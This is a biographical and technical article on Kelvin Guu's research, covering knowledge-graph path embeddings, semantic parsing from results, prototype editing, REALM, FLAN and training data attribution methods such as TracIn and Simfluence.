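# Kelvin Guu: from a Stanford doctorate in language processing to Google research on retrieval and training data attribution

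## Education and doctoral research, 2007–2018

Kelvin Guu received his doctorate from Stanford University in 2018 and joined Google the same year. He is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. He is best known for REALM, an early language model that retrieves information from documents; FLAN, an early paper on teaching models to follow instructions; and two papers on tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples.

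### Basic terms

A language model is a program that learns to predict missing or next words in text. In a December 2020 podcast interview with Albrecht and Qiu, *Kelvin Guu, Google AI*, Guu gave the example of blanking out "Hawaii" in a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born there, and having the model fill the gap. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss measures how badly it predicted. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and infinite for zero. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in small steps that lower the loss. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's uncertainty is about the same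 as in a random choice among 30 equally likely words.

Pre-training is a first round of training on a very large collection of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a specific task, such as sorting product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most of Guu's Stanford work predates this two-stage method. In the No Priors podcast episode *Personalizing AI Models with Kelvin Guu, Staff Research Scientist, Google Brain* (2023), he recalled that people still trained specialised models for specialised tasks as late as 2017. His own doctoral models mostly start from random parameters and learn one task each.

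An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an entity, with related items placed close together. The embedding of "pizza" should be closer to "macaroni" than to "invoice". Because embeddings are vectors, a program can add them, multiply them by matrices and measure the distances between them. Guu's first paper uses all three operations.

### Duke and Stanford

Guu studied mathematics at Duke University from 2007 to 2011, with a minor in biology. As an undergraduate he worked in biology labs, where he counted cells under a microscope, counted neuron firings, and watched video of a rat to see where it spent its time. He told Albrecht and Qiu that such tedious work slowed science down and that software could do much of it, so he started looking into how. After graduating he spent a year at Duke researching Bayesian statistics with David Dunson and Alex Hartemink, and in 2012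 he went to Stanford.

Guu did his PhD in the statistics department, but he told No Priors that he quickly moved to the natural language processing group. His adviser there was Percy Liang, a computer scientist who also worked during those years on influence functions, a statistical tool for tracing a prediction to training examples. Stanford's library record of the thesis, *Generating structures by editing prototypes* (2018), lists three other committee members: the statisticians Lester Mackey and Wing Hung Wong, and Christopher Manning, who works on language processing. The bibliography site dblp lists seven papers by Guu from 2015 to 2018, all co-authored with Liang. Panupong Pasupat and Evan Zheran Liu each co-authored three of them, and Tatsunori Hashimoto co-authored two.

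### Following chains of facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity, for example (Tad Lincoln, parents, Abraham Lincoln). A program can answer a compound question by following relations from one entity to the next. To answer "Where did Tad Lincoln's parents live?", it starts at Tad Lincoln, follows "parents" and then follows "location". This fails if any fact along the path is missing, and facts are often missing. In *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, Guu, Miller and Liang (2015) noted that Freebase, a large public knowledge base, had an entry for Tad Lincoln but lacked his ethnicity, which one could guess from his parents'.

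Their answer was to do the walking with embeddings. In one version each entity $e$ has a vector $x_e$, each relation $r$ has a matrix $W_r$, and the score of entity $t$ as the answer to a path starting at $s$ is

$$\text{score} = x_s^\top W_{r_1} W_{r_2} \cdots W_{r_k}\, x_t .$$

An extreme case shows why multiplication works. If the vectors have one slot per entity, each entity has a 1 in its own slot and 0 elsewhere, and $W_r$ has a 1 wherever relation $r$ links two entities, then the product counts the paths from $s$ to $t$. Every entity with a positive score is a right answer, but this exact lookup cannot infer missing facts. With much shorter vectors, the model cannot store each fact separately, so it has to generalise and can then guess missing facts. A simpler version, TransE, represents each relation as a vector too. It starts at the vector for Tad, adds those for "parents" and "location",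 and finds the nearest entity.

Earlier researchers had trained such models on single edges only. Guu and his co-authors found that this fails on chains of edges because training stops pulling the right answer closer once it beats the wrong ones by a set margin, and the leftover error adds up with each step. They therefore took random walks through the graph and trained on whole paths, up to five steps long. Their main measure was the mean quantile, the share of wrong candidates that the model ranks below the right one; random ranking would give 50%. In the best case, a restricted matrix model on the word database WordNet, path training raised the mean quantile from 59.7% to 90.4%, cutting the error by 76.2%. The gain for TransE on Freebase was far smaller, from 86.2% to 88.0%. Even when every edge in a Freebase question was in the training data, the full matrix model trained on single edges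 scored 49.3%, no better than chance; path training raised this to 82.1%.

Guu later came to think that knowledge bases could be only part of the solution. He told Albrecht and Qiu that knowledge bases are extremely effective when an algorithm has to reason over facts, but that it is hard to make them cover everything that might matter. His example was a customer service chatbot with categories for refunds and discounts. If a customer writes that his grandfather has died, the bot should say it is sorry, but nobody will have put that into the schema. Guu moved towards less structured sources of knowledge, and this research led to REALM.

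### Programs that are right by accident

The queries in the 2015 work were already written as chains of relations, whereas people ask questions in sentences. Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a program or formal query that a computer can execute. Examples labelled with the right program are hard to obtain because few people can write them. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) set out to learn only from examples labelled with the right result, which are easier to obtain.

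The danger is that a program can reach the right result for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, people stand in a row and an instruction sends the "man in the yellow hat" to the left of a woman dressed in blue. The correct program is `move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))`. But the man also happens to wear a red shirt and end up in position 1, so `move(hasShirt(red), 1)` produces the same scene. A model that gets credit for the second program learns that "man in the yellow hat" means a red shirt. In their data, an average example had at least 1,600 programs that gave the right result, almost all of them by accident.

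Two standard methods can learn from results alone. Both use $p(y \mid x)$, the total probability that the model gives to all programs turning input $x$ into the right result $y$. Reinforcement learning treats writing a program as a series of moves, with a reward of 1 for the right result and 0 otherwise, and maximises the *sum* of $p(y \mid x)$ over the training examples. Maximum marginal likelihood treats the program as a hidden variable and maximises the *product*. Guu and his co-authors showed that this is the only difference between the two objectives. Each training step raises the probability of the successful programs, and the choice of objective determines how much weight each program gets. In reinforcement learning the weight is the program's current probability, so an example that the model handles badly has hardly any effect. In marginal likelihood the weights within each example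 add up to 1, so hard examples count as much as easy ones.

Neither method eliminates accidental programs. If an accidental program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it receives about 99% of the upward push on probability, which widens the gap. Both methods also search mainly among programs to which the model already assigns high probability, and they tend to find short accidental programs first.

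The new method, RANDOMER, changes the search and the weights. It takes beam search from marginal likelihood, building programs piece by piece and keeping a fixed number of the best partial ones at each step. It takes random exploration from reinforcement learning, giving a randomly chosen candidate a place in the beam with a small probability. It then raises each successful program's weight to a power $\beta$ and rescales. At $\beta = 1$ this is ordinary marginal likelihood, and at $\beta = 0$ all successful programs in an example count equally. Programs that succeed by accident far outnumber correct ones, but Guu and his co-authors argue that the accidents follow no pattern from one example to the next, while the correct reading of "yellow hat" recurs whenever the words do, so its small updates add up.

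The table gives the share of test examples in which each system reached the right final state after five instructions, in three small worlds. SCENE is the world with hats and shirts.

| System | ALCHEMY | TANGRAMS | SCENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system (2016) | 52.3% | 27.6% | 14.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.6% | 37.3% | 33.9% |
| Marginal likelihood with beam search | 47.3% | 32.2% | 32.5% |
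| RANDOMER | 52.9% | 37.1% | 46.2% |

More than half of the jump on SCENE from 14.7% to 46.2% comes from the new neural network shared by the lower three rows, rather than from the learning method. Plain reinforcement learning did as well as RANDOMER on TANGRAMS, where a program can refer to objects only by number. RANDOMER helps most where there are many ways to refer to the same thing, which is where one would expect accidents to be worst. No single value of $\beta$ was best in all three worlds.

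Guu's group next tried to turn language directly into clicks and typing in a web browser, without writing a formal program first. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, turned a few human demonstrations into loose outlines ("click a textbox, then type something") and let the system explore only within them. On a copy of an airline's flight search form, the system earned an average reward of 0.97 with one demonstration, while an earlier system earned 0.57 with about 80. Pasupat, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping natural language commands to web elements*, collected 51,663 commands on 1,835 web pages; their main models picked the right element a little over half the time. Few others took up the problem. In 2020 Guu told Albrecht and Qiu that this was because the experiments needed a browser running without a display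 and various "hacky things", while researchers prefer a dataset they can simply download. That can't be the whole explanation, since the commands Pasupat and his co-authors collected were a downloadable dataset. *FLIN* (2020), a web navigation paper from another group, did discuss both papers, but it favored higher-level actions and used newly collected data.

### Editing instead of writing from scratch

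The thesis takes its title from a different line of work, on generating sentences by editing existing ones. Language models of the time wrote sentences from scratch, one word at a time, and their output tended to be short and bland. People often write a draft and then revise it. In *Generating Sentences by Editing Prototypes*, Guu, Hashimoto and colleagues (2017) built a model that picks a random sentence from its training data, called the prototype, and edits it. From the restaurant review "their food is great, and you can't beat the price", it produced "you can't beat the service and food here".

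Any prototype might in principle lead to a given sentence $x$, so the probability of $x$ is a sum over all prototypes $x'$ in the training set $\mathcal{X}$:

$$p(x) = \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} p(x \mid x')\, p(x'), \qquad p(x \mid x') = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\big[p_{\text{edit}}(x \mid x', z)\big].$$

Here $p(x')$ is the same for every prototype, and the edit vector $z$ is an embedding of the change to be made. A neural network called the editor takes the prototype and the edit vector as input and generates the new sentence.

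Computing this exactly is impractical, because the sum runs over the whole training set and the average over all possible edits. Guu and his co-authors replaced each with a lower bound and trained the model to raise the bound. For the sum, they kept only prototypes within a Jaccard distance of 0.5 from $x$, which they found quickly with a hashing technique. (The Jaccard distance is one minus the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together.) Dropping terms can only make the sum smaller, so the result is a lower bound. For the average over edits, almost every random $z$ is useless for getting from a particular $x'$ to a particular $x$, so a second component, the inverse editor, uses both sentences to propose a likely $z$. It adds up the embeddings of the inserted words, does the same for the deleted words, joins the two results and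 adds noise. The strength of the noise is fixed in advance to prevent training from squeezing all information out of the hidden vector, as it tended to do in earlier models of this family.

The approach depends on the sentences in a collection resembling one another. In the Yelp restaurant reviews, 70% of the test sentences were within the 0.5 distance of some training sentence. Sentences that share words can still differ in meaning, for example when only one contains "not", so human raters assessed 250 neighbouring pairs. They judged 84% at least roughly equivalent and found a negation or a change of topic in 7.2%.

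On Yelp reviews, the editor lowered perplexity to 26.9, from 39.0 for an ordinary neural model of the same design. Mixing the ordinary model with verbatim recall of training sentences gave only 38.1, so the benefit came from the editing and not from memory alone. On the One Billion Word benchmark, where fewer test sentences have a close neighbour in the training set, the gain was smaller, from 55.1 to 48.8, and a mixture of two conventional models did slightly better at 47.5. The editor assigns zero probability to a sentence that resembles nothing in the training set, so Guu and his colleagues mixed in the ordinary model with a weight of 10%. Human raters found the editor's sentences about as grammatical and plausible as those from the ordinary model at its best setting, and the editor's sentences were much more varied.

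The edit vectors carried some meaning of their own. For example, the vector that turns "this was a good restaurant" into "this was the best restaurant" should also turn "The cake was great" into "The cake was the greatest". The expected sentence came out first in 1% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of analogy. *CEV-LM* (2024) built on this idea, using edit vectors to steer a chosen attribute of a text.

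*A Retrieve-and-Edit Framework for Predicting Structured Outputs* (Hashimoto, Guu and colleagues, 2018) dealt with tasks, mainly code generation, where a random prototype is no use because the output has to answer a request. Given a description of a function, the system retrieves a training example with a similar description and edits that example's code. Two descriptions should count as similar if the code for one is easy to edit into the code for the other. Learning this similarity jointly with the editor would mean summing over all training examples at every step, which the researchers thought prohibitively slow, so they trained the retriever first (REALM later worked around a similar obstacle). A network compresses each description into a noisy embedding and is trained to reconstruct the code from it. Since the noise blurs neighbouring points together, reconstruction works best when neighbours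 have similar code. The retriever then returns the nearest training example, and the editor learns from the resulting pairs.

They scored the output by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. On Hearthstone, a benchmark that asks for the code behind cards in a computer game, retrieving and editing scored 70.0 against 60.4 for a standard model, though specialised systems that build in the programming language's grammar reached 79.2. On Python functions from GitHub, the score rose from 19.2 to 34.7. Most of that gain came from retrieval, since copying the retrieved code without editing already scored 29.9. Retrieving by plain word overlap scored clearly lower, at 23.1. But a retriever that learned only to reconstruct the description, and never saw the code, scored 29.8 and was only slightly behind on the other measures. These results strongly support retrieving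 an example, but give much weaker support for tailoring the retriever to the editing task.

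## Retrieval and instruction following at Google, 2018–2021

When Guu arrived at Google in 2018, his group was working on early ideas for pre-training language models, and BERT came out of that work. BERT learns by filling in blanked-out words in ordinary text. Guu told No Priors that BERT, unlike earlier models, turned out to hold a large amount of world knowledge that nobody had deliberately put in. He and his colleagues turned to retrieval as a way to get even more knowledge into a model.

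dblp lists nine papers by Guu from 2019 to 2021. Panupong Pasupat, his co-author from Stanford, had also moved to Google and worked on four of them; Kenton Lee worked on three. Guu, Lee and Pasupat wrote REALM with Zora Tung and Ming-Wei Chang. In 2021 Pasupat, Yuan Zhang and Guu went back to semantic parsing, this time with retrieval.

### How REALM works

BERT can fill the gap in "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", so it must store that fact somewhere in its parameters. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) argued that it is hard to tell which facts such a network has stored, or where, and that storing more of them takes a larger network. They instead trained their model to look facts up in Wikipedia.

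In a Google blog post, *REALM: Integrating Retrieval into Language Representation Models*, Chang and Guu (2020) gave the example "We paid twenty __ at the Buckingham Palace gift shop". The missing word, "pounds", is easier to guess with a passage saying that the palace is in London, and training should teach the model to find such passages.

One network turns the sentence $x$, with its blank, into an embedding. A second network has already done the same for every passage $z$ in a collection of just over 13 million, cut from English Wikipedia. The relevance of a passage is the inner product of the two embeddings (multiply them number by number and add up the results), and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

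$$s_z = u^\top v_z, \qquad p(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_z}}{\sum_{z'} e^{s_{z'}}} ,$$

where $u$ is the embedding of the sentence, $v_z$ is the embedding of passage $z$ and $s_z$ is the passage's score.

A third network, the reader, takes the sentence and one retrieved passage together and gives a probability $p(y \mid z, x)$ to the missing word $y$. The model's overall prediction is the average over passages, weighted by how relevant the retriever considers each one:

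$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x) .$$

The full sum covers all 13 million passages, but REALM uses only the few most probable ones because nearly all the others have a probability close to zero. During pre-training, it used eight candidates, including an empty document for blanks that could be filled without looking anything up.

Guu's thesis work on editing prototypes also summed over retrieved texts, but there word overlap decided which texts counted. In REALM the model learns for itself which ones help. Nobody labels the right passage, so the only signal is whether the reader filled the blank. The method is the marginal likelihood from Guu's semantic parsing research, with a document as the hidden variable where there used to be a program. Each training step changes the score of passage $z$ in proportion to

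$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x) .$$

The fraction compares the probability the reader gives the correct word with this passage to the average across passages. For example, if the retriever gives two passages a probability of 0.5 each, and the reader gives "pounds" a probability of 0.8 with the first and 0.2 with the second, the average is 0.5. The first passage gets a weight of (0.8/0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = +0.3 and the second gets (0.2/0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.3, so the retriever raises the first score and lowers the second. The weights always add up to zero, and a passage's score rises only if the passage helps the reader more than the currently retrieved passages do on average.

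The last factor, $p(z \mid x)$, causes trouble at the start of training. If the retriever had given the helpful passage a probability of 0.001, with the average still at 0.5, its weight would have been only 0.0006. An untrained retriever gives all the helpful passages tiny probabilities and returns irrelevant ones, so the reader learns to ignore the retrieved passages and the retriever gets no useful signal. Guu and his co-authors avoided this by first training the retriever on a simpler task, finding the document that a given sentence came from.

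REALM blanks out only names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", because a model can often guess other words from the rest of the sentence. It also cannot retrieve the passage the sentence came from. Otherwise the retriever would learn to look for exact copies.

The researchers give the example of a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct "because 3 is a ___ prime". BERT assigned the correct word, "Fermat", a probability of about one in 10<sup>14</sup>. REALM retrieved a passage about 257 being a Fermat prime, and given that passage, it assigned "Fermat" a probability of almost 1. Averaged over all eight candidate passages, the probability was 0.129.

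### Keeping the index fresh

To find the best passages, REALM has to compare the sentence's embedding with 13 million others. Fast search methods can do this approximately without checking every passage, but they need an index built in advance from the passage embeddings. Every training step changes the network that makes those embeddings, so the index goes out of date. A similar obstacle had led Hashimoto, Guu and their colleagues to train their code editor's retriever separately in 2018.

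REALM runs two jobs in parallel. The trainer sends a snapshot of its parameters to an index builder and keeps training. The builder re-embeds all the passages with the snapshot and sends back a new index. This cycle repeats about every 500 training steps, so a full run of 200,000 steps uses roughly 400 indexes. The index is always slightly stale, but REALM uses it only to choose candidate passages. It then recomputes their scores with the current parameters, so the weights $r(z)$ are correct for the retrieved passages.

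With an index 30 times as stale, REALM's accuracy on development questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%. That was below the 31.3% of a comparable system that had skipped REALM's pre-training.

### Question-answering results

Guu and his co-authors tested REALM on open-domain question answering, in which the system gets a question but no document. They fine-tuned it on each set of questions and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer. T5, a Google model, answers from its parameters alone. ORQA, an earlier system by Lee, Chang and Kristina Toutanova, retrieves passages much as REALM does, but it does not retrieve during language-model pre-training and it uses a fixed index.

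| System | Parameters | NaturalQuestions | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, base version | 223 million | 27.0% | 29.1% | not tested |
| T5, largest version | 11.3 billion | 34.5% | 37.4% | not tested |
| ORQA | 330 million | 33.3% | 36.4% | 30.1% |
| REALM, pre-trained on Wikipedia | 330 million | 39.2% | 40.2% | 46.8% |
| REALM, pre-trained on news | 330 million | 40.4% | 40.7% | 42.9% |

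REALM is most cleanly compared with ORQA, which used the same fine-tuning data and settings and differed only in pre-training. REALM scored 7 points higher on NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries, mostly because its retrieval was better. Before any fine-tuning, the right answer appeared in the top five passages for 38.5% of development questions, up from 13.9%. REALM's score fell by less than a point when the untrained reader was put back, and by about three when the old retriever was. The choice of which words to blank out was just as important, and most of the gain disappeared when they were chosen at random.

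The comparison with T5 drew more attention, because REALM outperformed it with about a thirtieth of the parameters. That count excludes the 13 million passages and their embeddings, which REALM also has to store. T5 also improved when it was trained with REALM's method of blanking out names and dates. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) lists that version of the largest T5 at 36.6% on NaturalQuestions, which reduces REALM's lead to 3.8 points, and at 44.7% on WebQuestions, 4 points ahead of REALM.

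However, the 2020 figures probably understate how well REALM works. The 2022 survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* describes later work that tuned REALM thoroughly, with larger batches, more passages for the reader and human labels for the evidence. That work found that the original had not been fine-tuned enough.

Lewis and his co-authors, most of them at Facebook AI Research, posted their paper in May 2020, three months after REALM. They credited REALM and ORQA with promising results but pointed out that both could only copy an answer from a passage. Their system, RAG, uses the same weighted sum over documents but generates free-form answers. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, RAG still got 11.8% of the NaturalQuestions right, where a system that copies would score zero.

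RAG also did without the rolling index. Lewis and his colleagues embedded the passages once, then trained only the question encoder and the generator. RAG scored 44.5% on NaturalQuestions against REALM's 40.4%. But its retriever benefited from earlier training on questions paired with passages that contained the answers, while REALM's pre-training used no such labels. RAG's result therefore shows that people with labelled questions could get good results without the most compute-intensive part of REALM, not that joint pre-training is useless.

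### Why retrieve at all?

On the No Priors podcast, Guu gave three reasons for using retrieval. The first, and the original goal of REALM, was to let a model use more facts than fit in its parameters by giving it access to documents. The second was to allow swapping a data source in or out, as with a database. The third was to provide fresh information, such as daily news about a sports team, without retraining the model.

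In his 2020 interview with Albrecht and Qiu, he used the basketball player LeBron James to illustrate the last point. A model trained on recent text should say that James plays for the Lakers. If James changes teams, Guu said, it would be absurd to spend several million dollars retraining the model to correct one fact. He added that other facts would change too, and he wanted the model to understand those implications. Replacing a document can correct the fact about James's team, but it does much less for the related facts unless someone has updated all the other documents too. Lewis and his colleagues showed that they could update RAG's knowledge by replacing its document index.

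Guu already saw retrieval and large models as points on a spectrum rather than as rivals. He told Albrecht and Qiu that a system like REALM becomes something like GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, if it has a very large reader and very few documents. If the reader is trivial and the documents hold all the knowledge, it becomes a nearest-neighbour lookup.

By 2023 he had moved somewhat towards the GPT-3 approach. He told No Priors that larger models increasingly absorb common knowledge from the web if it appears often enough in the training text. He now found modularity the more compelling reason for retrieval, which could keep personal information out of the main model, for example, or adapt a model to a company with its own specialised information. Few organisations can afford to build a large model from scratch, so most will want to add to an existing one with little effort.

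He also thought retrieval was of limited use to such customers. It suits precise facts, such as a Wi-Fi password. But if a company's code is in a programming language that nobody else uses, retrieving one piece of it will not teach the model the language. Guu thought a model trained on that code would adapt faster.

The capacity argument still appears in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), which cites REALM and two later systems, RETRO and Atlas, as evidence that retrieval can move knowledge out of the parameters and so change what pre-training has to accomplish. The paper also notes that much of the literature on retrieval-augmented generation has a narrower aim, making answers more factual at the time of use. That aim is closer to what Lewis and his colleagues built than to REALM.

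### FLAN and instruction tuning

REALM still needed fine-tuning for each task. GPT-3 could often do without it if the prompt included a few solved examples ("few-shot"), but it did much worse on many tasks with no examples ("zero-shot"). A model trained only to continue text may continue an instruction instead of following it. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) report in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that their untuned model, when asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

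Their remedy was instruction tuning. They took 62 existing datasets (Guu rounded this up to a hundred on No Priors) and wrote ten templates for each, phrasing the task as they would to a person. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a movie review instead of judging one. They then fine-tuned a Google language model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture and named the result FLAN. The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and added less than 2% to the number of training steps.

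Guu was one of four lead contributors. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Maarten Bosma had the original idea and built the first version, while Guu proposed and implemented the task clusters and the evaluation based on them, which tested whether FLAN could do new types of tasks. If a model has trained on one set of movie reviews, a good score on another set is weak evidence that it can follow unfamiliar instructions. The team therefore sorted the 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. For each cluster they tested, they held it out and tuned a separate model on the rest. Where two clusters were too similar, such as paraphrase detection and judging whether one sentence follows from another, they held out both.

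FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets, and beat GPT-3 given solved examples on 10. These counts use the template that worked best on a separate development set. On OpenBookQA, which has four-way multiple-choice questions based on given facts, the untuned model scored 41.8%, GPT-3 57.6% and FLAN, averaged over templates, 77.4%. Instruction tuning helped little when the task was already to finish a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to, many of which had that format.

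The instructions accounted for much of the gain. On four held-out clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2, while a model tuned on the same data without instructions scored 37.3 and one given only the name of the task and dataset scored about 47. Adding more clusters to the training mixture generally helped, and performance showed no sign of levelling off at seven clusters. Writing more templates per dataset made almost no difference, which surprised the team.

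Model size made the biggest difference. Wei and his colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved on unseen tasks, while the three smaller ones got worse. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

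This can't be a general rule about small models, because other groups got instruction tuning to work on models with 11 billion parameters and on far smaller ones. The smaller FLAN models may have trained for too long. Zhong, Lee and colleagues found in *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* (2021) that a model with 770 million parameters got worse at new tasks when they trained it for 20 times as long as usual. Wei and his colleagues reported only the final state of each model, so their results don't show whether the smaller ones did better earlier in training.

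### Claims to have come first

Guu has credited REALM with coining the term "retrieval-augmented", and himself with co-inventing post-training, the training after pre-training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The first claim is wrong, because Zhao and Cho (2018) used the term in February 2018, two years before REALM, in the title of an image recognition paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. They described "retrieval-augmented deep learning" as an existing approach and gave Guu's own 2017 paper on editing prototypes as an example. REALM may still have been the first to apply the term to language model pre-training. Its technical claim is sounder, since *To Memorize or to Retrieve* places it among the first systems to build retrieval directly into pre-training. The phrase "retrieval-augmented generation",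 now the usual name for the approach, comes from Lewis and his colleagues.

The second claim depends on the meaning of "post-training", a term older than FLAN. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BERT Post-Training for Review Reading Comprehension and Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, used it more narrowly than it is used today, for an extra round of training between BERT's pre-training and its fine-tuning.

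In April 2021, five months before FLAN, two groups published the idea of tuning a model on many described tasks so that it can do new ones. Zhong and his colleagues turned 43 classification datasets into yes-or-no questions. When testing, they kept similar datasets out of training, much as Guu's clusters did, but their rule was looser and let a model tested on movie reviews train on classifying emotions. They found that 770 million parameters worked better than 220 million and predicted that still larger models would improve further. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, collected 61 tasks along with the instructions that researchers had originally written for paid crowd workers. Their model did 19% better on unseen tasks with the instructions than without them. A later version of the paper describes FLAN as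 concurrent work.

FLAN showed that this also worked in a model about a thousand times larger than the one Mishra and his colleagues used, without any solved examples, and on tasks from translation to logical inference. Guu's account on No Priors was more modest than the claim to have co-invented post-training. He said that researchers had done multitask training with instructions many times before, and that the surprise was how few tasks a model had to train on before it could handle a new one. Many people had expected it to need thousands.

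He also said that InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, came next because FLAN had worked. But InstructGPT's method, which combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human ratings, has another source in an earlier OpenAI paper on training a summariser this way from human comparisons. Guu himself had recommended that paper to Albrecht and Qiu in December 2020, nine months before FLAN. Developers in 2026 routinely use both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. Guu helped to establish instruction tuning, as one of several researchers who arrived at it within a few months of each other.

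## Tracing model behaviour to training examples, 2020–2023

In their December 2020 interview, Albrecht and Qiu asked Guu where GPT-3 gets its tendency to continue patterns, such as the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. Guu said, as "a complete guess in the dark", that the model may have learned it from the many lists on the web, such as ten things to do on vacation. One test would be to train a model only on lists, or on everything except lists.

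He also suggested influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more. He didn't know how accurate they were or whether they would work at that scale. He pointed out that they measure examples one at a time. If a model learns the same habit from thousands or millions of lists, each list has hardly any effect on its own, so a low score for every list would not show that lists are unimportant.

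Guu went on to co-author two papers on the subject, in 2022 and 2023. The second tried to fix this weakness.

### Influence functions and TracIn

Training data attribution means finding which training examples caused a model to behave as it does. A training example is a proponent if it lowers the loss on the test example being studied, and an opponent if it raises that loss. The most obvious way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results, which requires a separate training run for each example.

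Influence functions avoid the retraining. They come from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, Guu's doctoral adviser, adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The method uses gradients. The gradient of an example's loss, $\nabla L(z)$, is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the loss changes when that parameter increases slightly. The influence of training example $z$ on test example $z_{\text{test}}$ is

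$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z) .$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. The term $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ estimates which way the trained parameters would move if $z$ counted slightly more, and multiplying by the other gradient converts this into a change in the test loss. A negative result means $z$ is a proponent. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so everyone who uses the method on language models has to approximate it.

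TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how much the loss on a test example fell at the steps where the model trained on a given training example. Recording this at every step takes a lot of computation, so the practical version, TracIn-CP, uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it takes the inner product of the loss gradients for the two examples. If the gradients point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the loss on one example should also lower it on the other.

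### Fact tracing

Attribution is hard to test on a language model's knowledge because nobody knows which of its millions of training documents taught it a given fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* by teaching a model new facts themselves. Ekin Akyürek and Jacob Andreas were at MIT, and the other five authors, including Guu, were at Google.

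The researchers looked for facts that a pre-trained model, mT5, got wrong, and fine-tuned it on sentences stating them. They counted a fact as newly learned if the right answer was missing from the model's top three answers before fine-tuning and came first afterwards. The sentences stating that fact were the known proponents, and a good attribution method should rank them above all others.

The researchers built two datasets. FTRACE-TREX has about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from Wikipedia summaries, with 31,479 test queries. Because its facts are real, the model may have partly learned some of them already, and it may infer one fact from another, such as Obama's birth in Hawaii from his birth in Honolulu. FTRACE-SYNTH avoids both problems by using random relations between 5,000 made-up entities. Each entity has several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", to make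 word matching less useful.

Scoring every training example took too much computation, so each method ranked a smaller set: all the true proponents, the 100 best matches from an ordinary search method called BM25, 100 examples with the same answer as the query and 100 random ones. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, and does not use the language model. The main score was the mean reciprocal rank, in which a query scores 100 if the highest-ranked true proponent comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if third, and so on.

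On FTRACE-TREX, BM25 scored 77.55. TracIn scored 48.56 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 62.38 with pre-training checkpoints. Comparing the model's internal embeddings of the two texts scored up to 64.29, and the best combination of TracIn and embeddings reached 67.66. That combination was about level with BM25 on a second measure, which counted how many of the proponents ranked in the top ten. On FTRACE-SYNTH the order was reversed, with TracIn scoring 100, embeddings 99.58 and BM25 87.69.

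Akyürek and colleagues attributed part of TracIn's trouble on real facts to saturation. Once a model predicts a fact well, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, which leaves TracIn little to measure. This fits the odd result that checkpoints from before the model learned the facts worked better than later ones. Both attribution methods did best when they used only the model's first layer, which turns words into embeddings. This suggests that they were partly matching the words themselves.

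BM25's win over the other methods on FTRACE-TREX is more certain than its loss to them on FTRACE-SYNTH. The smaller candidate set already contained BM25's best matches, so BM25 would have scored the same on the full data, but the other methods faced fewer wrong candidates than they would in practice. The number of candidates can greatly affect a method's score. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested TRAK, a later gradient method, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It scored 40.1 with a small candidate set and 0.1 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences.

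### Simfluence: simulating a training run

Influence functions and TracIn both give each training example a single score and assume that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' scores. In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) argued that this assumption fails when examples overlap. Influence functions split the credit among overlapping examples, so 100 examples of an essential fact can each rank below one example of something minor but unique. TracIn tends to credit whichever copy came first in training.

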